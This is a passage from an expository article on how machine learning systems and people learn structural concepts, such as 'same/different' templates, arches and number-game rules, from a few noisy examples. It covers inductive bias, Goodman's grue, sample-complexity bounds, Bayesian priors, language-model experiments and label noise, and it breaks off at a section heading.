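# Learning a structural concept from a few noisy examples: how machine learning systems do it and where they fail

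## What it means to learn a structural concept from a few examples

Concept learning is the part of machine learning concerned with inferring a category or rule from examples. In the simplest sense, a concept is a set. The concept "red things" is the set of everything red, and each red thing is an instance of it. A learner receives some instances, often with labeled non-instances, and must then classify a new case, called the query. Each example given before the query is called a shot, so one-shot learning means learning from one example and few-shot learning means learning from a few.

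A structural concept is defined by relations among the parts of an example, whatever those parts happen to be. One such concept is "two matching things followed by a different one". Two apples and a pear fit it, as do two car horns and a whistle, or the letters QQR. These cases have no colour, shape or sound in common. They share only two relations: the first part equals the second, and the third differs from both. Knowing everything about apples and pears would therefore not help a learner judge the car horns. By contrast, a learner can tell whether something is red just by looking at its colour. Palindromes and rhyme schemes are also structural concepts, and so is the behaviour of a computer program, which stays the same when a programmer renames all the variables.

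### Winston's arch

Patrick Winston gave the problem its first clear statement in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970), written under Marvin Minsky. He built a program that learned about structures made of children's blocks. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) goes through the program's best-known lesson, in which it learned the concept "arch" from four scenes.

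The program did not compare pictures. It turned each scene into a network, with a node for every block and labelled arrows for relations such as "supports" and "touches". Two scenes that look quite different produce the same network if their blocks stand in the same relations, so much of the work of ignoring appearances was over before any learning began. The lesson then ran like this:

1. The teacher shows two upright blocks holding up a third and labels the scene an arch. The program stores the whole network under that name. Nothing yet separates the essential relations from the incidental ones.
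2. The teacher pushes the two uprights together, so that no gap remains. The program finds that "arch" is the closest match in its memory and tentatively identifies the scene as one. The teacher rejects this. The main difference between the two networks is that the uprights now touch, so the program attaches a "rejection pointer" to that relation: from now on, touching uprights rule out an arch.
3. In the next scene the uprights no longer support the top block, and the teacher again says that this is not an arch. The program adds an "enforcement pointer" to the support relation, which turns support from something the first arch happened to have into something every arch must have.
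4. The teacher puts a wedge on top in place of the brick and says that this is an arch. Now the description has to become wider. The most cautious repair would be a new class, "brick or wedge". Winston's program instead looked in memory for the smallest existing class that contained both, and found "prism". Had the new top been a pyramid, the smallest class would have been "object", meaning any body at all.

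At the end the program's concept of an arch was a prism-shaped body resting on two upright blocks that do not touch each other.

Scenes 2 and 3 are near misses, which are non-instances that fail in one important respect. A learner can therefore tell which difference matters, and this is most of the reason four scenes were enough. A pile of rubble is not an arch either, but it differs from one in dozens of ways, so a learner cannot tell from it which differences matter.

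The rest of the reason is that Winston had already given the program the relations, the classes of shapes, and an order of priority among differences. Minsky and Papert acknowledged that the concept it learned depended on which examples the teacher chose, on their order, and on the concepts already in memory, and that a bad order could permanently mislead the program. In a second lesson, on "column", the program had learned from stacks of three blocks when the teacher presented a stack of four as another column. The smallest class in memory that contained both three and four was "integer", so the program concluded that a column may have any number of blocks. Minsky and Papert thought that whether this was too rash depended on too many other things for the question to make much sense. A program that already had the concept "small integer" would have drawn a narrower conclusion from the same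 scenes.

### Templates and unseen symbols

The modern version of the problem uses only symbols instead of blocks. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) defines it through templates. A template is a string that may contain wildcards, written here as Greek letters, as well as ordinary symbols. A substitution replaces each wildcard with a symbol, using the same symbol wherever that wildcard recurs and different symbols for different wildcards. The template ααβ therefore yields AAB, QQR and 778, but not AAA or ABA. Ordinary symbols in a template stay as they are, and no wildcard can be replaced with one of them. So ααβST matches QQRST, but not QQQST, where α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, where β would be S.

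Each template *z* carries a label, *f*\*(*z*). To make a training example, one draws a template at random, draws a substitution at random, and records the resulting string together with the template's label. A learner's output is a function *f̂* from strings to numbers. It "generalises on unseen symbols" if, for every string *x* that matches one of the templates *z*,

(*f̂*(*x*) − *f*\*(*z*))² ≤ ε

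with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. The demanding word is "every". It takes in strings whose symbols never occurred in training. For the task to make sense, no string may match two templates at once, since such a string would have no single correct label.

The smallest interesting case has two templates, αα with the label +1 for "same" and αβ with the label −1 for "different". Suppose the training data consist of four strings.

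| String | Label |
|---|---|
| AA | +1 (same) |
| BB | +1 (same) |
| AB | −1 (different) |
| BA | −1 (different) |

The queries are CC and CD, and the right answers are +1 and −1. A lookup table would label all four training strings correctly but have no entry for either query.

Scoring each letter separately does not work either. Suppose a learner gives each letter a score for each position, adds the two scores, and answers "same" when the total is above some threshold *t*. Write *a*₁ for the score of A in first place, *b*₂ for B in second place, and so on. To get AA and BB right, the learner needs *a*₁ + *a*₂ > *t* and *b*₁ + *b*₂ > *t*, so the four scores must total more than 2*t*. To get AB and BA right, it needs *a*₁ + *b*₂ < *t* and *b*₁ + *a*₂ < *t*, so the same four scores must total less than 2*t*. No set of scores can meet both conditions. Even for the training strings, then, the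 learner has to consider how the letters combine, and to go on to classify CC correctly it must have learned equality itself.

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, explain why the training and test symbols should be kept entirely separate. With any overlap, a network might do well by memorising quirks of the training set, so a good score would no longer show that it had learned equality. They were reopening a dispute from around 2000, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the neural networks of the day could not extend even "is identical to" to new items. Geiger and colleagues agreed with Marcus about networks that give every object or property its own input, because a new object then uses an input that was never trained. But they found that this limit disappeared when each object was a pattern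 of numbers spread over shared inputs. In one of their tests, the network was given a new symbol and had to continue the pattern ABA by producing a different symbol and then the first one again.

Templates can also describe tasks other than letter puzzles. Boix-Adserà and colleagues give the example "If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?", which covers both Alice giving Bob oranges and Rob giving Ada apples. The answer here is always 5, but in other tasks the answer is one of the substituted symbols, as when a short program stores a word under a variable name and then prints it. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) treats these two kinds of task separately, because a model may infer the rule correctly and still fail to produce a symbol it has never had to produce before.

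### The machines that do the learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs on the training examples move closer to the desired ones.

A transformer is a type of neural network for sequences of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer. The key step is attention, in which each position takes in a weighted mixture of information from the others. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the output gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A language model is a network that predicts text in this way, and nearly all current ones are transformers.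 Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of general text before anyone gives it a particular task.

In in-context learning, a user puts a few examples into the prompt and the model picks up the task from them, with no change to its weights. A prompt might list AA as same, AB as different and BB as same, then end with CD and a blank.

Every system in common use today learns by adjusting numbers. Minsky and Papert would have been surprised that such systems can learn structural concepts, because they held that a machine which learns this way could not even describe "a circle inside a square". They had a strong case about the simple one-layer machines of their time, but they were wrong to suspect that adding layers would not solve the problem.

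A symbol can be "unseen" because it was absent from training, or only because its role in the prompt is new. Lazić and colleagues trained a small ten-layer transformer from scratch on logic problems of the form "if A then B; A; is B true?" and held 100 tokens out of training, so the test symbols were new to the network. A large language model has seen the letter C many times in training, and only its role in the prompt is new. There are occasional exceptions, such as the 99 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 models that the developers deliberately left unused. But a failure on tokens like those does not show that the same model would fail on CC and CD.

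### Where the examples are few

Claims about learning from "a few examples" can refer to very different amounts of learning, because "few" often describes only the examples in the prompt. A language model that solves the same/different task from four pairs has already been pretrained on a vast amount of text, including many passages where it matters whether two names are the same. The four pairs may do little more than show the model which familiar relation the user means.

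A model can also learn from few examples through fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a small set of examples for one task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the effect remains after the examples are gone. For example, fifty labelled pairs can push the model towards equality or towards a pattern that happens to occur in those pairs.

The hardest case is a system that has seen only a few examples of the concept in all its data. Winston's program comes close, since it learned "arch" from four scenes, but Winston had hand-coded what a modern network would have to learn. Transformers that start from random weights can learn template tasks, as Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved, but only from large and varied training sets. Animal experiments do not settle what a learner without such prior knowledge should be able to learn from a few examples. Geiger and colleagues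 cite experiments in which bees learned the concept of identity from a small set of trials, and others in which animals needed thousands or even tens of thousands.

### Examples that are wrong or distracting

Winston's program treated every label as correct. If the teacher had mistakenly labeled scene 2 an arch, the program would not have attached its rejection pointer, and its arches could have had touching uprights. Real data contain such mistakes, in more than one form.

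Label noise means that the stated answer is wrong, as when the pair is AB and the teacher marks it "same". The template framework includes a milder version, in which labels are numbers and a random amount shifts each one, so a +1 might arrive as 0.8 or 1.3. Feature noise means that the input has been corrupted, as when the pair was AA, correctly labeled "same", and a typing error turned the second A into a B. In both the AB and AA cases, the learner receives the string AB with the label "same", and it can't tell from that example alone whether the input or the label is wrong.

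Irrelevant features are recorded correctly but have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose that each pair is written in red or blue ink. The color does harm only when it happens to line up with the labels, for instance when AA and BB are both in red and AB and BA are both in blue. "Red means same" then fits the data as well as equality does. A rule like this, which fits the examples through a surface feature instead of the intended relation, is called a shortcut.

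Small samples make such accidents common. If the ink for each of the four pairs is chosen at random, its colour correlates perfectly with the labels in 2 of the 16 possible arrangements, or one in eight. With ten independent features (ink, size, typeface and so on), the chance that at least one correlates perfectly is about 74%. With twenty pairs, the chance for a single feature is about one in half a million. The names of the symbols are irrelevant features too, and Guan and Bradic analyse how the accidental reuse of names across training examples can make a classifier deviate from the rule it would otherwise learn.

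### The format of an ARC puzzle

The best-known test of this kind of learning is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the input grid of every pair into its output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and must work out the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell. A single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

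A very easy puzzle in this style might take a row of three cells as input. In the first example pair, the cells are red, red and blue, and the output is a single blue cell. In the second, they are green, yellow and green, and the output is a single yellow cell. The query is grey, orange, orange. Someone who has worked out the rule, "keep the odd one out", will answer with one grey cell. Real puzzles are much harder. Their rules may involve symmetry, counting, or one shape enclosing another, and nobody tells the solver which to look for.

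The pairs are called the shots, and the new grid is called the query. The pairs are meant to be free of errors, so ARC does not test how a learner copes with noise. It does not test unseen symbols either, since the same ten colours recur throughout. Instead, each puzzle is meant to have a new rule. The solver has to construct the answer cell by cell, whereas the same/different task requires only a choice between two labels.

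## Why a few examples never settle the rule, and how a prior chooses

The two example pairs in the odd-one-out puzzle also fit the rule "if the first two cells match, keep the third; otherwise keep the second". This rule correctly turns red, red, blue into blue, and green, yellow, green into yellow. But it turns grey, orange, orange into orange rather than grey. Most people would mark that answer wrong, though they couldn't justify doing so from the two pairs alone.

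More pairs would eliminate this particular rule and leave others standing. The general argument is short:

1. Examples fix the answer only for the cases among them. There are 676 two-letter strings over the alphabet A to Z, and the four labelled strings of the same/different task (AA, BB, AB and BA) leave 672 of them open. Each way of filling in the missing labels is a rule that fits, which makes 2⁶⁷² rules.
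2. The labels cannot rank these rules, because every one of them reproduces all four labels. Exactly half of the rules put CC under "same". For each rule that does, another agrees with it on every other string and puts CC under "different".
3. So a learner that gives CC a definite label must have some reason to prefer one half to the other, and that reason cannot have come from the four labels.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit the same examples. Winston built his program's bias by hand. A neural network's bias comes from its design, its starting weights, its training method and any data it has already learned from.

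Step 2 covers only the labels. How someone chose the examples can also carry information, and it carries a great deal in the number game described below.

### Green or grue

A learner told to continue the pattern it has seen still needs a bias, because its examples fit more than one pattern. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented property "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before a chosen date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the examples fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if the second rule is true, the first emerald that a miner digs up in 2030 will be blue.

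The same trick works on letters. We can call a string "samish" if it uses only A and B and its letters match, or if it uses any other letter and its letters differ. AA and BB are samish and AB and BA are not, so "samish" fits the four training labels as well as "same" does. A learner that learned "samish" would get both CC and CD wrong.

How simple a rule looks depends on the vocabulary used to write it. People usually object that grue is artificial because its definition contains a date and an "or". Goodman replied that green has the same kind of definition for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" means blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise. For that person, "green" means "grue if observed before 2030, and bleen otherwise".

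Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, meaning that people have a long record of successful predictions about green things and none about grue things. That describes what people do, but it doesn't explain why the habit works. W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped the bias, because animals whose inborn sense of similarity matched the real divisions in nature tended to survive. Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that the emeralds in the sample are grue only because somebody observed them in time. Had they stayed in the ground until 2030, they would still have been green, and so not grue, which makes them a poor guide to whether the emeralds still in the ground are grue. Jackson's reply seems the best of these, and it also fits the letters, since "samish" changes its meaning exactly where the training set stops. But it relies on knowing that digging up an emerald does not change its colour, and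 the learner has to bring that knowledge to the examples.

The dispute is easier for a machine in one respect. A program or network has definite basic operations, and these determine which rules are short or easy for it. Knowing this helps predict which rule the machine will choose, but doesn't show whether that rule is correct.

### How many rules there are to choose from

Suppose each example is a list of ten yes-or-no features, such as "is red" or "has a handle". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists. A concept can include or exclude each of them, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts, a number with 309 digits.

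A learner's hypothesis space is the set of rules it will consider. One learner might consider only simple conjunctions, such as "red, with a handle and not striped". A conjunction can require, forbid or ignore each of ten features, so there are just 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them.

A standard result in learning theory turns such counts into numbers of examples. Write |*H*| for the number of rules in the hypothesis space and *m* for the number of examples. If

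*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the space that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. To see why, take a rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and *m* examples in a row with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such bad rules. The chance that any of them survives is therefore at most |*H*| exp(−ε*m*), and the bound follows from requiring that this be no more than δ.

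With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 7,128 examples if all 2¹⁰²⁴ concepts are possible, and 140 if only conjunctions are. The first figure is absurdly high, because a learner could see every distinct input once in only 1,024 examples. But while every concept remains possible, no cleverer method could do more than memorise, because half of the rules that fit the examples include any given unseen input and half exclude it.

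A learner that considers only conjunctions will never learn the rule "features 1 and 2 have the same value", however many examples it gets. The rule is not a conjunction, since yes-yes and no-no both satisfy it. Adding relations to the hypothesis space would barely enlarge it. Ten features make 45 pairs, so including "these two agree" and "these two differ" for each pair adds 90 rules to the 59,049, and the bound stays at 140. For structural concepts, then, having the right relations in the space matters much more than a slight difference in its size.

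Even 140 examples is too many to count as a few, and this formula cannot give a number that small. It gives 30 even when the space contains only the correct rule, which leaves nothing to learn. It also treats all the rules that fit alike, and it assumes random examples with correct labels. Learning from four examples requires a ranking of the rules that fit, or examples that carry more information than their labels, and preferably both.

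### Bayes' rule and the number game

A prior is such a ranking in numerical form. It gives each hypothesis *h* a probability P(*h*) before the learner sees any examples, and Bayes' rule updates that probability in the light of the examples *X*:

P(*h* | *X*) = P(*X* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*X* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

The term P(*X* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if *h* is the rule. The sum runs over all the hypotheses, so the updated probabilities add to one. To judge a new case, the learner adds the updated probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it.

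*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) tested this account of human learning on eight people. In the number game, a hidden program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100. The player sees one or more accepted numbers, picked at random, and rates how likely the program is to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only 16, players gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings dropped below one half about two or three numbers beyond the examples.

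Tenenbaum explained the jump to "powers of two" by what he called the size principle. If the program draws its examples at random from the concept, then a concept with |*h*| members produces any particular member with probability 1/|*h*|, and *n* particular members in a row with probability (1/|*h*|)ⁿ. There are 6 powers of two up to 100, counting from 2, and 50 even numbers. Each example therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, and the four examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 favour it by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, before accounting for priors. A program that accepted all even numbers could have produced these examples, but it would rarely draw four powers of two in a row.

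Here is the calculation for a learner that starts with just four hypotheses and finds them equally plausible.

| Hypothesis | Members up to 100 | Probability after 16 | Probability after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 51% | 99.98% |
| Squares | 10 | 31% | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 12% | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 6% | 0.02% |

After one example, this learner gives 36 a 49% chance of belonging to the concept, because three of the four hypotheses include it. After four examples, the same formula gives a chance of only 0.02%.

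Tenenbaum's full model had 5,083 hypotheses. Half of the prior probability was split equally among mathematical properties, and the other half went to intervals such as "16 to 23", with medium-sized intervals favored. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. Without the size principle, it accounted for 74%. A version that always chose the smallest concept that fitted the examples, instead of averaging over several concepts, accounted for 47%.

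The size principle alone cannot choose the rule. The concept "16, 8, 2 and 64, and nothing else" has only four members, so the examples are (6/4)⁴, or about 5, times as likely under it as under "powers of two". The model ranks "powers of two" higher only because its hypothesis space leaves out the four-member concept, which amounts to giving that concept a prior of zero.

Likelihood favours memorising much more strongly when the concept is structural. Suppose a learner sees AAB, QQR and KKT. The template ααβ covers 26 × 25 = 650 strings and "any three letters" covers 17,576, so the examples are (17,576/650)³, or about 20,000, times more likely under the template. But a bare list of the three examples covers only three strings, so they are (650/3)³, or about 10 million, times more likely under the list than under the template.

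The template can still win because it has about 900 billion rival lists, one for each way to pick three strings out of 17,576. If the learner gives the template as much prior probability as all of those lists combined, each list's share is so small that the template wins by about 89,000 to 1. The penalty on each list comes from dividing a fixed total among so many, and doesn't require judging lists to be ugly or complicated. Priors that favour short programs generalise this idea.

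### When the examples are not draws from the concept

The figure of 4,800 to 1 depends on how the examples were chosen. Navarro, Dry and Lee describe the two extreme cases in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. Under strong sampling, somebody draws the examples from the concept, as in the number game. Under weak sampling, somebody picks cases without regard to the concept and then reports whether they belong to it. If a player happened to ask about 16, 8, 2 and 64 and the program accepted all four, those answers would rule out "squares" but would not separate "powers of two" from "even numbers", so the odds between those two would stay where the prior had put them.

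Navarro and colleagues also define the cases in between. If a learner believes that each example is a strong sample with probability θ, the likelihood of one example that fits is

(1 − θ)/*N* + θ/|*h*|

where *N* is the number of possible items, here 100. With θ = 1 the odds for "powers of two" over "even numbers" are the familiar 4,800 to 1. They fall to about 1,200 to 1 with θ = 0.5, and to about 30 to 1 with θ = 0.1. In two experiments on simple one-dimensional generalisation, most people's judgements fitted some mixture of the two assumptions, and the mixture varied widely from person to person. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, likewise found that people obeyed the size principle more often when the experiment made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently even then.

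The same/different task is closer to weak sampling if strings of both kinds arrive with labels and the chance of seeing a given string does not depend on which rule is correct. The labels then only eliminate rules, only the prior ranks the remaining ones, and step 2 of the argument holds in full. ARC puzzles and Winston's near misses are different because someone designs the examples to display the rule. All these calculations also assume that the examples are correct. A stray 15 would permanently rule out "powers of two" unless the likelihood allows for errors.

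### Which rules language models prefer

No one explicitly specifies a language model's prior, so researchers have to infer its preferences from its answers. In 2000, the psychologist Jacob Feldman reported that people find a concept harder to learn the longer its shortest logical formula is. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) asked whether the same holds for in-context learning.

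Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that defined a made-up word, "bnik", by example. A positive example might be that there are 15 apples, Alice has 10 of them, and Alice has bnik of the apples. Each prompt contained ten positive and ten negative examples, followed by a new case. Each hidden concept was a condition on the two numbers, and its complexity was the number of operators in the shortest formula for it. "Less than 5" has a complexity of 1, and "between 5 and 10" has a complexity of 3 because it takes two comparisons and an "and". They sampled 18 concepts at each level from 1 to 5 and tested four open models from 2024 on 1,000 prompts per concept. The right answer was "yes" for half the prompts and "no" for the other half.

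Accuracy fell as complexity rose. Google's Gemma 2 9B dropped from 83% at level 1 to 66% at level 5, and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B dropped from 90% to 74%. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was between −0.85 and −0.96 for the four models. However, each correlation was calculated from only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.065).

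It is less clear that this amounts to a prior for simplicity. Even a learner with no preference between the rules would have more room for error on "between 5 and 10" after twenty examples, because that rule has two boundaries to locate and "less than 5" has one. A direct test would use examples that fit both a simple rule and a more complicated one, then check which rule the model follows. Wang and colleagues discarded concepts with close rivals, such as "more than 5, but not 7", because a model that had learned only "more than 5" would score almost as well.

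Wang's (2025) master's thesis, *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models*, extended the work with a comparison that returns to Goodman's point. Wang tested five copies of K2-65B, an open language model, that its developers had saved during training. All five were more accurate at learning "more than" a given fraction than "less than" it, and the gap tended to be larger in the earlier copies. The two concepts have the same complexity in Wang's grammar, but if the "less than" sign is removed, "less than" becomes a longer formula built from "not" and "more than". Other researchers have found that people are also slower and make more mistakes with "less than". So the model may well prefer simple rules, but the experimenter has to discover the vocabulary in which they are simple.

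Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. They used 255 sets of examples from an existing human dataset and asked the model about every number from 1 to 100. It found mathematical rules much as people do when given three or four examples, but when given only one, it rarely accepted any other number.

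To find out why, they removed parts of a Bayesian model and measured how far each version's answers were from the observed ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For people, the full model fitted best of the main variants, at 0.30 after tuning, and the version without priors fitted worst, at 0.66. For o1-mini, the version without priors fitted best, at 0.42, against 0.49 for the full model. This matches o1-mini's behaviour, because a learner that follows the size principle without a prior will pick the smallest concept that fits, which after the single example 16 is 16 alone.

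This comparison calls for some caution because the human figures average yes-or-no answers from at least nine people, while the model's figures average ten runs of the same model. The human pattern may be smooth partly because people disagreed with each other. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B produced less systematic patterns than o1-mini. All of these models are now old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on a 2026 model.

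A language model can also be part of a learner designed to be Bayesian. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), OpenAI's Codex model proposed concepts in plain English based on the example numbers, and a smaller language model supplied the prior by scoring how plausible each description was. When the system drew its hypotheses from the prior without using the examples, it matched human judgements poorly, because there were too many possible concepts to find the right one by chance.

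### Putting a prior into a neural network

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, set out to train a chosen prior over formal languages into a neural network. A formal language is a set of strings that share an abstract rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior came from a Bayesian learner by Yang and Piantadosi, which builds definitions from primitives such as "one or more copies of" and gives higher probability to definitions that use fewer primitives.

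McCoy and Griffiths sampled languages from this prior and used them for meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Their network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a memory of earlier tokens. In each of 25,000 episodes, they trained a copy of the network on strings from one sampled language, tested the copy on further strings from that language, and used its errors to adjust the original network's starting weights. The goal was to find starting weights from which the network could learn any language of this kind in a few steps.

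They then tried 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used to test the Bayesian learner. To reach a given score, an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner, while the meta-trained LSTM came close to the Bayesian learner's efficiency. The meta-trained LSTM took five minutes or less per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. On 8.6 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, meta-training reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, only from 19.75 to 19.66.

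The network had clearly acquired a useful bias. To check whether it was the intended one, McCoy and Griffiths repeated the meta-training without the repetition primitive, and the resulting network did much worse on languages that need repetition. This result fits a distilled prior, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the network lacked practice with repetition.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-training gives networks useful mechanisms rather than a prior for simplicity. They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 formal languages, sampling mostly simple ones in some runs and mostly complex ones in others, though the range of complexity was limited. They found no real difference in later learning, whereas training on mostly complex languages should have hurt it if the networks were acquiring a simplicity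 prior. Meta-training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on all 5,000, provided that the language required a useful mechanism such as counting. GRUs, a related type of network that cannot count in the same way, gained nothing. The researchers inferred the mechanism from the LSTMs' behaviour and did not look inside the networks for a counter.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, August 2026) objects to calling a network's starting weights a "prior". A Bayesian learner's prior keeps counting against implausible rules however long learning continues, whereas good starting weights lose influence as training moves the network away from them. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data when there were 10 or 100 examples.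 When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network overfitted. Its errors fell on the training strings but rose on new strings, most clearly in languages where memorised strings were of little help.

They also questioned the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. One of the 56 languages consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 training strings, the longest of which had 16 a's, the meta-trained network had a perfect score, but it could predict where a string should end only for up to 38 a's. It failed at every longer length up to the limit of 1,000. With 100,000 training strings, it succeeded for up to 45 a's. Yang and Piantadosi's learner had found the rule itself, which works for any number of a's.

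## Noise: telling an exception from a different rule

Once the likelihood allows for errors, a stray 15 counts against "powers of two" without ruling it out. An example that does not fit may then be a mistake, or the rule may be a different one.

Suppose a teacher labels ten pairs of letters. KK, TT, AA and PP are "same", and KT, BD, AP and RE are "different", but AE and OU are also "same". The rule "the letters match" mislabels AE and OU, while the longer rule "the letters match, or both are vowels" fits all ten pairs. For a new pair, IU, the first rule gives "different" and the second gives "same".

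Let η be the probability that the teacher gets a label wrong, and assume that the errors are independent. A rule that misses *k* of *n* labels then has the likelihood

ηᵏ(1 − η)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With η = 0.1, the likelihood is about 0.35 for the longer rule and 0.0043 for the simple one. The eight pairs that both rules get right cancel out, so the ratio is (0.9/0.1)² = 81. The simple rule is therefore more probable only if its prior is more than 81 times that of the longer rule. If each extra bit in a rule's description halves its prior, this requires the longer rule's description to be more than about 6.3 bits longer.

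Whether the simple rule is more probable than a rule with a second condition depends on the vocabulary, as with "grue". Suppose a learner uses one bit to say that there is a second condition and six more to pick it from a list of 64. Given the ten pairs, the simple rule then has a probability of 61%. If the list has only 32 conditions, that probability falls to 44% on the same pairs.

A rule that lists its exceptions one by one is much easier to reject. There are 228,150 ways to choose two exceptions from the 676 two-letter strings, and each gives a different patched version of the simple rule. If the learner gives the simple rule as much prior probability as all the patched versions together, the simple rule beats "the letters match, except that AE and OU also count" by about 2,800 to 1. Exceptions are strong evidence against a simple rule when a short phrase describes them all.

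### Why small samples suffer most

At an error rate of 10%, 26% of all sets of ten examples contain two or more wrong labels, so the two misses are not very surprising under the simple rule. In a set of a hundred, the chance of twenty or more wrong labels is only about 0.2%. Twenty misses would favor a rule that fits every example by odds of 81¹⁰, or more than 10¹⁹, to 1, which no ordinary preference for short rules could outweigh. With ten examples, the choice of rule still depends on the prior, and a learner with a slightly wrong prior will choose the wrong rule.

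Small samples also lack redundancy. Winston's program learned something different from each of its four scenes, so the other scenes could not make up for a wrong label. At an error rate of 10%, a lesson of four scenes has a 34% chance of containing at least one wrong label.

More examples help most when the rules disagree about them. Each further vowel pair that the teacher marks "different" divides the ratio of 81 by nine, so two of them would leave the rules equally well supported. Another hundred consonant pairs would not change the ratio, because the rules agree on those.

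The figure of 81 also assumes that the learner knows the error rate η. If it knows only that η is below one half and treats all such values as equally likely, averaging over them gives odds of about 46 to 1. The assumption that errors are independent matters more. If the teacher copied both odd labels from the same faulty answer key, they amount to one mistake, and the odds should be nearer 9 than 81. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes the same problem for an agent that tracks its progress through a task using unreliable labels. When the agent stays where it is and receives the same label again, its update rule counts that label as new evidence, so its confidence grows without justification.

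### How many more examples noise demands

The classical analysis is Angluin and Laird's *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1987). Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with formalising the simplest kind of label noise, in which each label is independently flipped at random. Their learner uses no prior and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. With enough examples, this works as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong on average. The learner doesn't need to be told the exact error rate, because it can estimate the rate itself.

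Noise at rate η multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor comes from the cases on which the true rule and a rival disagree. Each label in these cases matches the true rule with probability 1 − η and the rival with probability η. After *n* such labels, the true rule has matched *n*(1 − 2η) more than the rival on average, while the random variation in this lead grows only like √*n*. The lead exceeds the variation once *n* passes 1/(1 − 2η)².

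| Error rate η | Odds against a rule that misses two more labels than its rival | Extra length that would cancel those odds | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,801 to 1 | 13.3 bits | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 81 to 1 | 6.3 bits | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 16 to 1 | 4.0 bits | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 5.4 to 1 | 2.4 bits | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 2.25 to 1 | 1.2 bits | 25 times |

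At an error rate of 50%, the labels carry no information and the last column becomes infinite. As a rough guide, an error rate of 30% raises the number of random examples that is enough for conjunctions of ten features from 140 to about 875.

Label noise increases the number of examples needed to choose between two rules. If the labels are clean, one example on which the rules disagree is enough. With 10% noise, a majority vote over three such examples picks the right rule 97% of the time. With 30% noise, it takes fifteen to reach 95%, which is more than most few-shot prompts contain in total.

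So the classical guarantee is little help to a few-shot learner. On the ten letter pairs, choosing the rule with the fewest misses would give the vowel rule, whichever rule was true. Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest misses is computationally intractable in general. However, they gave an efficient method for one important class of formulas, which join several conditions with "and", where each condition is an "or" of at most *k* features.

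### Language models that have to state the rule

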